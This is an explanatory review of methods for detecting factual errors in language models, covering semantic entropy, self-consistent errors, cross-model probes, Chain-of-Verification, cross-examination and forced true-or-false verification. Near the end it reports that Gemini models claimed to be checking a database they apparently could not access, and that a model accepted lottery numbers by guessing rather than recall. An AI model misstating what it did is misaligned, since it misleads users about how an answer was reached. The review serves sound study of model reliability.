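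The researchers still counted every wrong answer in their experiments, whatever its cause, so they describe their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. But 0.790 is the relevant figure for someone who wants to catch false claims of all kinds.

The method does much worse on misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones on average, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist who was not involved in the 2024 study, said in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* that it "only covers one little corner of this space". How many of a model's errors the method can catch depends on how many vary between samples.

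### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured errors that repeat across samples. They took each model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more samples at 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

This test separates the two kinds of error less sharply than their names imply. If a model gives a wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. Some errors classed as inconsistent are therefore nearly as stable as the self-consistent ones. Answers also vary less at this low temperature than at the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

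Tan and colleagues counted both types of error in nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 family and four from Llama 3, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science dataset. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so disagreement can reveal a smaller share of the errors in a larger model. Self-consistent errors may persist because larger models give more uniform answers in general, so some errors that used to vary become fixed as others disappear. The study doesn't include any of today's leading models, so it's unclear how far the trend continues.

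The researchers then built two test sets for each model, with equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors alongside correct answers. The table gives the AUROC of several detectors for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
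|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes on its own and another model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. The same problem appeared with the other models. Across all four models and both sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones.

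Much of this gap follows from how self-consistent errors are defined. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed and then tested a detector that measures disagreement, so it had almost nothing to detect. Its AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little between samples, and the detector rates them as more likely to be wrong than the errors. The probe's results are more informative because it doesn't compare samples and still did worse on self-consistent errors.

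Darshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, tried to measure how much of the gap remains without this circularity. They drew three answers per question from four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and called an error repeated if at least two of the answers matched. A disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.34–0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80–0.96 on other errors, but they note that the score measures almost the same thing as the definition of a repeated error.

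A fairer test used two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. A classifier judged each answer by how the model's confidence changed during those steps, without using the other samples. For LLaDA, the classifier's AUROC was 0.09–0.12 lower on repeated errors than on other errors. For Dream, the difference went the same way on all three sets of questions but was statistically significant on only one. Repeated errors therefore seem harder to detect, but by much less than the disagreement score suggests. The classifier's AUROC on them was 0.60–0.79, compared with 0.5 for chance.

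### How common repeated errors are

In the experiments by Darshan and colleagues, repeated errors made up 16–30% of all errors for Dream and 59–77% for the other three models. They counted an error as repeated if two of three answers matched, which is a much looser standard than Tan and colleagues used, so these figures would be lower with 15 samples. Even so, the models differ enough that someone who chooses a detector from results on one model could badly misjudge how many errors it will miss on another.

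Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, may make errors more stable. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five models 22,267 factual questions before and after this training. Wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training, rising from 97 to 1,366 in Mistral-7B. When the researchers drew ten new samples for each of these errors in the post-trained models, the models kept giving the same false name for 68.4% of them.

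They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 after it. Farquhar and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.79 for models that had also been post-trained, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. The difference may come from the models, the questions or the length of the answers, so 0.51 may not be typical of all assistants. Reasoning before answering probably makes errors more stable too, since Althoubi found that it makes a model's wrong answers match more often.

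A model may repeat the same error across samples even when it has the right answer. *HACK* (2025) found that 9–43% of hallucinations about facts the models knew came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

### Adding a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues noticed that different models seldom share self-consistent errors. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They used this in a cross-model probe, the last detector in their table:

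1. Give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, called the verifier, and record its internal activations.
2. Train one probe on the first model's activations and another on the verifier's, using answers already labeled as right or wrong.
3. Combine the two error scores as (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂, and choose the weight λ that works best on a separate set of examples.

The verifier doesn't generate an answer or a verdict, so the check needs only one pass through it. On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained and tested on the same set of questions, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they were trained on one set and tested on the other, which is closer to real use.

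Some of this gain probably comes from using a more knowledgeable verifier. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the model itself had an AUROC of 0.825, while a probe on Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.869. The best weight λ was 1, so the smaller model's activations added nothing. A comparison of two small verifiers gives better evidence that a different model family helps. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B each reached about 0.81 alone, but combining each with the original probe gave 0.836 for Qwen and 0.845 for Llama. This difference is small and comes from one model's answers to one set of questions.

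The 9.6% figure may also overstate how independent the two models are. Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large as Qwen2.5-14B and probably knew many of the answers. The figure also excludes questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer in most but not all of its samples. Shared errors are common in tests with many models.

Darshan and colleagues also compared two models, but they measured whether each model repeated its own errors rather than whether both gave the same wrong answer. Of the 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, LLaDA repeated its error on 248, Dream on 84, and both on 67. If the repeats were unrelated, about 60 questions would fall in both groups, so knowing that one model repeated its error barely helps predict whether the other will.

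### Changing the question or its context

Another way to expose a stable error is to change the question as well as draw new samples. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in many equivalent wordings, with different instructions and temperatures. With about ten rewordings, at least one variation produced the right answer for 62% of the questions that the models had first answered wrongly. For 36%, every variation produced a wrong answer. The paper calls these persistent errors confabulations, which is nearly the opposite of what the word means in the semantic entropy paper.

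For the typical question in this group, only 17% of the rewordings gave the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. A few of these right answers may have been lucky guesses, and most would lose a vote, so the 62% figure doesn't mean that voting over rewordings would fix most errors.

Having one of the instructions tell the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain had a larger effect, reducing the share of persistent errors from 36% to 4%. For most of the others, at least one variation produced an expression of uncertainty. This suggests that many errors that survive rewording are guesses that the model will drop if it is allowed to express uncertainty. However, Kim and colleagues applied these labels only to questions that the models had first answered wrongly, so the results don't show how often the same instruction would make a model withhold a correct answer.

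In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the surrounding context more aggressively. They found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers who agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. A model can therefore give the same correct answer in every sample and still change it when the context is misleading.

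To predict which answers would hold up, they developed a measure called neighbor-consistency belief. It combines the model's accuracy on a question with its accuracy on related questions, of which there were about eight per fact:

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions. If a model always names the right official but answers three questions about that person correctly 90%, 80% and 30% of the time, the score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3)^(1/3) = 0.6.

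Xu and colleagues ranked the consistently correct answers by this score and compared the top and bottom 35%. When other speakers pushed a wrong answer or a misleading topic, accuracy fell by 11–19% in the top group and 23–29% in the bottom group, depending on the model. Knowledge of related facts seems to make a correct answer more robust.

But the method doesn't distinguish firmly held knowledge from firmly held errors. Computing the score requires the right answers to all of the questions, and anyone who had them wouldn't need a detector. The stress tests also included only answers that were initially correct, so we can't tell from them whether stable errors would change more easily. A version without an answer key could check whether the related answers are consistent, but a model with a coherent set of false beliefs would pass. Applying pressure and distrusting any answer that changes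 wouldn't work either, since the model abandoned about two thirds of its correct answers in the first experiment.

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) compared right and wrong answers that a model gave consistently, using only questions on which its five samples largely agreed. They added a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model, and measured how much this changed the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the model's weights. They hypothesized that a well-supported fact stays stable under such noise, while a memorized error depends on a narrow pattern that the noise disrupts.

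The method had an AUROC of 0.70–0.78 on these questions, compared with 0.58–0.71 for semantic entropy. The tests used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on three sets of questions. In two of the six comparisons, the best competing method was within about one point. The method requires access to the model's weights, so users of most commercial systems can't apply it. Liew and colleagues warn that it may flag rare facts as errors, because a model may also have memorized rare facts from only a few examples.

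## Chain-of-Verification: asking separate questions about a draft

In Chain-of-Verification, a model corrects its own draft by asking and answering questions about it, instead of only flagging doubtful claims for someone else to fix. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tried versions in which the model could see the draft while answering and versions in which it could not. The paper is therefore an early test of whether hiding a text from its checker improves the check.

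### The four steps

The same model performs every step without looking anything up. In the paper's main example, a user asks for the names of politicians born in New York City.

1. The model writes a draft as usual. ChatGPT's list included Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. Given the request and the draft, the model writes questions that would test the draft's claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
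3. The model answers the questions. It places Clinton's birth in Chicago, Trump's in Queens, New York, and Bloomberg's in Boston.
4. Given the draft, the questions and the answers, the model writes a revised response. The new list keeps Trump and drops Clinton and Bloomberg.

All three birthplaces are correct, so the model had the information it needed to avoid the mistakes in its draft.

The variants differ mainly in how the model carries out the third step:

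- In the joint version, a single prompt both plans and answers the questions, with the draft in view.
- In the two-step version, a new prompt contains all the questions but not the draft.
- In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers.
- Factor-and-revise adds a comparison to the factored version. For each question, another prompt shows the model the original claim and the new answer, and the model labels the claim consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent.

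Dhuliawala and colleagues hid the draft because models tend to repeat what is already in their context, including their own mistakes. Only the answering step uses a fresh context, because the model must see the draft again to revise it. The revision prompt introduces the new answers as coming from "another source".

### Results by variant

The experiments used Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023 that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompts included worked examples. There were four tasks:

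- 56 list questions built from the Wikidata database, such as politicians born in Boston
- 55 harder list questions based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films
- 418 questions from MultiSpanQA that need several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year
- short biographies, which an automatic checker called FActScore compared with retrieved text

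| Task and measure | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor-and-revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| True / false names per list | 0.59 / 2.95 | 0.41 / 0.98 | 0.38 / 0.68 | 0.38 / 0.79 | – |
| Category lists, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| True / false names per list | 0.55 / 4.05 | 0.30 / 1.69 | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 1.52 | – |
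| MultiSpanQA, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Precision / recall | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.50 / 0.42 | – | 0.50 / 0.46 | – |
| Biographies, facts supported | 55.9% | 60.8% | – | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Supported / unsupported facts each | 9.3 / 7.3 | 7.8 / 5.0 | – | 7.5 / 4.2 | 8.8 / 3.5 |

The last row is approximate because it is the average number of facts multiplied by the average share supported. One published count for the two-step version on the category lists also looks wrong, since 0.50 true and 0.52 false names would give a precision of 0.49, not 0.21. The factored version's counts are slightly off too, since they imply a precision of 0.25.

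Every variant raised precision, but the share of true facts lost varied a lot. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version removed 77% of the false names but also 36% of the correct ones, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. Out of every 100 names in the drafts, about 17 were correct. After revision, about 30 names remained, of which 11 were correct. On biographies, factor-and-revise removed about half of the unsupported facts and only about 5% of the supported ones. Recall rose on MultiSpanQA, so the revisions must have added some correct answers that were missing from the drafts.

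Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks, but on three of them most of the improvement came from asking the questions at all. On biographies, the joint version added 4.9 points to the draft's score, and the factored version added another 2.9. The exception was the category lists, where the joint version lost 45% of the true names and the factored version lost 5%. That comparison rests on only about 30 true names (55 drafts averaging 0.55 each). Separating the questions from each other had no clear benefit, since the two-step version beat the factored one on Wikidata and roughly matched it on the category lists.

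On biographies, the largest gain from one variant to the next came from the explicit comparison in factor-and-revise, which raised the score from 63.7% to 71.4%. In this step, the model sees the original claim only after it has answered the question without it. With the comparison added, Llama 65B scored higher than ChatGPT (58.7%) and Perplexity AI (61.6%), which could search for sources. Perplexity AI was still better on very rare facts.

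### Why separate questions help

Dhuliawala and colleagues found a large generation-verification gap in Llama. Only about 17% of the names in its Wikidata lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. Recalling people who fit a description is harder than recalling the birthplace of a person already named, and Chain-of-Verification replaces the harder task with the easier one.

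An error in the answers is also more likely to remove a true name than to keep a false one. If the model gives the wrong birthplace for a politician born in Boston, the name will probably be dropped, but a wrong birthplace for one born in Chicago is still unlikely to be Boston, so that name is dropped anyway. Since the model answers about 30% of the questions wrongly, we would expect it to lose around a third of the true names.

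### Yes-or-no questions and open questions

The wording of the questions also matters. On the category lists, Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open questions, which ask for a fact, with yes-or-no questions, which state the fact and ask whether it is true. In the factored version, precision was 0.22 with open questions, 0.19 with yes-or-no questions, and 0.16 with a fixed yes-or-no template that asked whether each item answered the original question. In the joint version, open and yes-or-no questions both gave 0.15.

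They attribute this to the model's tendency to agree with a claim stated in a question, whether or not it is true. They asked ChatGPT when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, and it correctly answered July 29, 1957. When they asked whether he was born on July 27, 1957, it said yes. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then named a hospital in Washington, D.C., as his birthplace.

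A yes-or-no question puts the draft's claim back into a context meant to exclude it, so the model can still copy the claim. That would explain why the question format made no difference in the joint version, where the model could see the draft anyway. But the evidence is weak. The difference is three points of precision on 55 questions, and the examples of agreement are a few ChatGPT screenshots, not measurements on Llama. Forced true-or-false checks test this tendency to say yes more directly.

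### Cross-examination

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, developed a related method modeled on the questioning of witnesses in court. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, and another, the examiner, questions it over several turns:

1. The examiner receives the claim and writes questions about it, which the examinee answers.
2. The examiner reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions, for at most five turns.
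3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct. If it gives no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim. The same model can perform both roles with different prompts. Unlike in factored Chain-of-Verification, the examinee still sees its claim while it answers, so this isn't a fresh-context check. The examiner looks for contradictions that appear even though seeing the claim encourages the examinee to stay consistent with it.

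Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B on 1,000 questions from each of four factual tests. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure identified only 18–23% of its false claims, while a single cross-examination identified 65–70%. Taking the majority verdict of three examinations raised this to 71–78% and also improved precision on all four tests. Some of this gain may come from the majority vote overriding examinations that ended without a clear verdict, which made up 9–15% of the total.

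This is one of the more encouraging results for repeated checking, though how much it helped depended on how many claims were false initially. On LAMA, a set of simple facts, GPT-3 was right 79.8% of the time. Per 1,000 claims, the majority of three examinations rejected about 157 of the 202 false ones and 38 of the 798 true ones, so 94.5% of the accepted claims were true. On PopQA, which includes many rare entities, the share of true claims rose from 43.9% to 68.7%, so nearly a third of the accepted claims were still false.

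The benefit of the follow-up questions is less clear than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They report a large drop in F1 when they removed the follow-ups, for example from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions with GPT-3. But the 78.0 comes from a majority vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. Compared with a single examination, removing the follow-ups lowered GPT-3's F1 by at most one point on three of the tests and by 3.9 points on PopQA.

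The researchers also had GPT-3 write deliberately false answers and examined those. A single examination rejected 98.4% of them on TriviaQA, but only 64.6% of the wrong answers GPT-3 gave when asked for correct ones. The deliberately false answers were also easier to catch on two of the other tests, though not on LAMA. Testing a verifier on planted errors can therefore make it look better than it is at catching a model's own mistakes, probably because a model asked for a wrong answer could often have given the right one.

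Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations to see where the method failed. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered some of the questions incorrectly. For instance, ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six), and repeated the number when the examiner asked. The researchers suggest that a model may have a consistent set of false beliefs. The examinee could also have copied the claim from its context, which a factored check would have prevented.

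### Tests on later models

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of Chain-of-Verification's variants on the leading models of 2026. The closest tests used models from 2024 and early 2025 and had mixed results.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, applied factor-and-revise to Llama 3.1, using an adapted public implementation. They asked for detailed answers to four sets of prompts and scored them with VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them against search results. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the F1 score changed by between −2.5 and +0.6 points. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell on every set, by 3.8 to 19.0 points. GPT-4o rated the 70B model's original answers more helpful than the revised ones in more than 60% of comparisons on each set.

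Chen and colleagues explain that the revised answers were often shorter, with high precision but much lower recall. This may account for most of the conflict with the 2023 results on biographies. FActScore measured the share of stated facts that were supported, so a shorter biography could score higher. VeriScore's F1 also penalizes an answer for having too few supported facts. Adding retrieved passages to the verification step improved the scores in all eight comparisons, but giving the model passages before it wrote anything worked better.

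The small changes in the 70B model's scores are too uncertain to interpret. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that two VeriScore runs on the same responses extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods tested. VeriScore also gives credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question. The 8B model's larger losses are harder to attribute to the scoring, because Chen and colleagues scored the original and revised answers the same way.

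Other methods that rely on the model's own knowledge also lose correct material. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that self-consistency and a method that probes what a model knows reduced wrong answers mainly by having the model abstain, which also removed many correct answers. Training models to check facts as part of their reasoning preserved more of the correct answers.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested Chain-of-Verification on about 100 questions from each of several benchmarks and averaged the results over a range of models. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 83.0% on HotpotQA and fell from 80.0% to 78.5% on CommonsenseQA. On GPQA it doubled from 18.6% to 37.4%, but the starting figure is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so much of the gain probably came from something other than corrected facts, such as fixing answers in the wrong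 format. The paper's cost table also lists only one model call per problem for Chain-of-Verification, so the model may have been able to see the draft when it answered the verification questions.

Tie and colleagues found that self-correction methods in general gave little benefit to models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek-V3, which they include in this group, stayed close to its original accuracy on most tests. They suggest that such models already catch many of their mistakes while reasoning.

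They also found that with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, the method corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers on three difficult tests and changed 7.5% of the right answers to wrong ones. If a share a of the original answers is right, the method raises accuracy only when 0.408(1 − a) is greater than 0.075a, so a must be below about 84%. On HotpotQA alone, the rates were 52.1% and 6.7%, which puts the break-even point at about 89%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already answered 88.3% of those questions correctly, so at these rates the check would have improved its accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

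## Forced true-or-false checks of a claim

A more direct check than asking questions about a draft is to show the model one of the draft's claims and ask whether it is true. The procedure, forced binary verification, has three steps:

1. Take one claim and reword it so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with the museum's name.
2. Put the claim in a fresh context and ask for a verdict of true or false, with no other answer allowed.
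3. Repeat this in further sessions, count the verdicts, and keep the claim if most of them are "true".

True-or-false checks are appealing because judging a claim may be easier than producing it, just as people often recognize a name they couldn't recall. The model only has to choose between two words instead of finding the right sequence of tokens in its whole vocabulary. But the verifier sees the claim, so it may just agree with it. Dhuliawala and colleagues suspected this when their yes-or-no questions did slightly worse than open ones.

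### P(True)

The method goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters answer questions, then showed each model the question again with a "proposed answer" and two options, (A) True and (B) False. They recorded the probability the model gave to option (A), which they called P(True), instead of sampling a verdict.

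One reading of P(True) gives the same information as a very large number of repeated calls. If P(True) is 0.7, about 70% of sampled verdicts will be "true". Counting verdicts estimates the same number more slowly, but it is the only option when a company hides the probabilities. If the model reasons before its verdict, the two methods differ because the reasoning varies from call to call.

The largest model was well calibrated on answers taken from multiple-choice tests, so about 80% of the answers with a P(True) of 0.8 were correct. It did worse on its own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, their P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that it may be overconfident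 about them.

With examples in the prompt, the check was still useful. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than the average answer, and the difference grew with model size. On short-answer questions, showing the verifier five sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. This gave it information about how much the answers disagreed.

### Facts a model can recognize but not recall

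Testing whether judging is easier than producing requires knowing how often a model has seen a fact, which is nearly impossible for real facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, got around this by inventing facts and training models on them. They measured two abilities. The generation utility is the average probability that the model gives the correct answer to a question. The verification utility is

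U = (1 − α) × P(accepts a correct claim) + α × P(rejects an incorrect claim),

where α is the share of claims that are incorrect. A verifier that always gives the more common verdict scores max(α, 1 − α), so a corrected version subtracts this amount. If only one claim in ten is wrong, accepting everything scores 0.9 and a useful verifier has to do better. The score also depends on which incorrect claims the test includes, since "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London".

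The researchers made up 150 facts, such as "the drug Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease", and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They trained eight open models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. After each training pass through the sentences, they asked the models to name the cure and to judge claims about it. They asked both whether each claim was correct and whether it was incorrect, to offset any tendency to agree.

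All eight models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could recognize Hoibalbali as the cure but not name it. This gap usually closed with more training, but never for the smallest Phi-4 model. When the researchers continued training on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the facts, while their accuracy at verifying them declined more slowly and leveled off higher.

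These results probably overstate how well a verifier would do on realistic errors. The paper's examples of false claims pair an invented cure with a real disease such as malaria. A model could pass that test by recognizing that two strange names belong together, without having to tell the right cure from a plausible wrong one.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. When asked for the cure, the models soon gave only the new answer, but when asked whether each answer was true, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The new sentences didn't include any statement that the old answer was wrong, and news articles often don't include such corrections either. For example, an article about a museum's new director may not mention the previous one. A draft that names the previous director as the current one could then pass every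 true-or-false check, even though the model checking it would give the right name if asked who the director is.

### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using facts from 2002 to 2024 with different amounts of web coverage. These were closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, which many sources report; scores of NBA basketball games; and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, which few people write about after the draw. They made the false statements by changing index values by up to 2%, game scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five lottery numbers.

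The models did best on the stock index and worst on the lottery, and generally did better on recent years. They could neither produce nor verify facts with little coverage, could verify but often not produce those with more, and could usually do both for those with the most. This matches the order in which the smaller models learned the invented facts. The table gives averages over the three kinds of facts.

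| Model | Reasoning effort | Correct answers produced | True statements accepted | False statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Low | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 | Medium | 45% | 90% | 61% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Low | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Medium | 31% | 91% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 64% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | 62% | 89% | 75% |
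| Gemini 3 Flash | Medium | 62% | 90% | 77% |

At low effort, GPT 5.4 scored 0.73 on verification and 0.45 on generation, but guessing inflates the verification score more. Guessing scores 0.5 on a balanced set of true and false statements and almost 0 when the task is to produce a basketball score. The paper's correction for guessing lowers GPT 5.4's verification score to 0.23. The two abilities are hard to measure on one scale, and a verification score above a generation score doesn't mean that the verdicts are reliable.

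More reasoning made the GPT models accept more statements, both true and false. GPT 5.4 mini's acceptance of true statements rose from 71% to 91%, but its rejection of false ones fell from 54% to 43%. The two Gemini models in the table changed much less.

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the practical benefit with a dispute. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose Alice and Bob remember different scores, Alice is right, and they ask the model about each score separately. If the two verdicts are independent, the model will accept only Alice's score 70% of the time and only Bob's 2% of the time. In the remaining cases, more than a quarter of the total, it will accept both scores or neither, leaving the dispute unresolved. Someone who already has candidate answers can therefore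 learn more from checking them than from asking for the score.

The models also had trouble with outdated answers. When asked whether a song held a certain place on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week, they were more likely to reject a random top-ten song than one that held that place a week earlier or later. This resembles the earlier experiment in which models accepted both old and new answers, but here the models may have confused the dates because they are so close together.

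### Sensitivity and bias

A verifier can accept a false claim because it can't distinguish it from a true one, or because it accepts claims too readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study recognition, separates these two causes. It assumes that each claim produces an internal signal of how true it seems. The signals for true and false claims form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, and the verifier accepts every claim whose signal is above a threshold.

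The sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations. The bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. If H is the share of true claims accepted and F is the share of false claims accepted, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the verifier can't tell true from false, and a negative c means that it leans toward yes.

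In the earlier example with 100 claims, the verifier accepted 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Since z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.40) is −0.25, its sensitivity (d′) is 1.90 and its bias (c) is −0.70. With the same sensitivity and no bias, it would accept 83% of true claims and 17% of false ones. A stricter prompt could produce this change without making the verifier any better at telling true claims from false ones. Someone who tests the prompt only on false claims would see a large improvement and miss the additional true claims it rejects.

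### A model's own wrong answers

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured both quantities in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The model gave short answers to 7,227 trivia questions without writing out its reasoning. In a separate prompt, the researchers showed it each question with its answer, labeled "Your answer", and told it to reply Y if the answer was correct or N if it wasn't.

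The model had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34. Keeping only the accepted answers would have raised the share of correct answers from 75.5% to about 82%. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another company, had a similar d′ of 1.63.

The researchers then had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each of 1,929 of the questions. The hard ones were plausible and close in meaning to the correct answer, the easy ones were related to the topic but clearly wrong, and the unrelated ones came from a different subject. In the prompts with these answers, they replaced "Your answer" with "The candidate's answer".

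| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Share accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Supplied, hard | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| Supplied, easy | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Supplied, unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

The supplied answers were all meant to be wrong, so the shares of them that the model accepted are easier to compare than the values of d′, which also depend on how often the model accepts correct answers.

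The experiment doesn't show that Gemma favors its own answers because it wrote them. The model's own wrong answers all come from questions it failed to answer correctly. The supplied wrong answers cover the whole set of questions, most of which the model had answered correctly, so it often had the knowledge to reject them. The change in prompt wording could also have affected the results. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the results to how plausible the answers are rather than to authorship alone. A fairer test would use supplied wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong.

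A new session that presents the claim as someone else's would fix the problem if the wording "Your answer" caused it, but it won't help if the model accepts a wrong answer because the answer fits what it learned in training. The second explanation fits Kadavath and colleagues' results better, because their verification prompt didn't say who had written the proposed answer, and the models still had more trouble judging their own answers.

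The lean toward yes also depends on the task. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma leaned slightly toward no for pairs whose correct label was "neutral". It accepted only 55% of its correct answers and 34% of its wrong ones. A user therefore can't measure a verifier's bias on one task and use that measurement to correct for it on every other task.

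When Gemma rejected one of its wrong trivia answers, it almost always gave a different answer on the next attempt, but only about a third of the new answers were correct.

### Allowing "I don't know"

A forced verdict hides the verifier's confidence. A claim with a P(True) of 0.55 and one with 0.99 both come out as "true". Repeating the call can reveal the difference if the verdicts vary. Another solution is to let the verifier decline to give a verdict.

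In Davidson and colleagues' experiment, the commercial models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often refused to give lottery numbers, and they refused more often on the kinds of facts they were likely to get wrong. But no model ever refused to judge whether a set of numbers was correct, although this required the same kind of knowledge. Gemini models sometimes wrote that they were checking a database, which they apparently couldn't do. Two other responses reached verdicts without any memory of the draw. In one, about a 2002 draw, a model reasoned that it couldn't look up the numbers but that statements in such prompts usually match the records, so it accepted them. In the other, it suspected that such specific numbers had been fabricated as a test.

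Adding an option doesn't guarantee that a model will use it properly. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply because even their largest model chose that option too rarely. Giving the model twenty worked examples didn't solve the problem. However, models may use "I don't know" differently, because it admits ignorance, while "none of the above" makes a claim about the other options.

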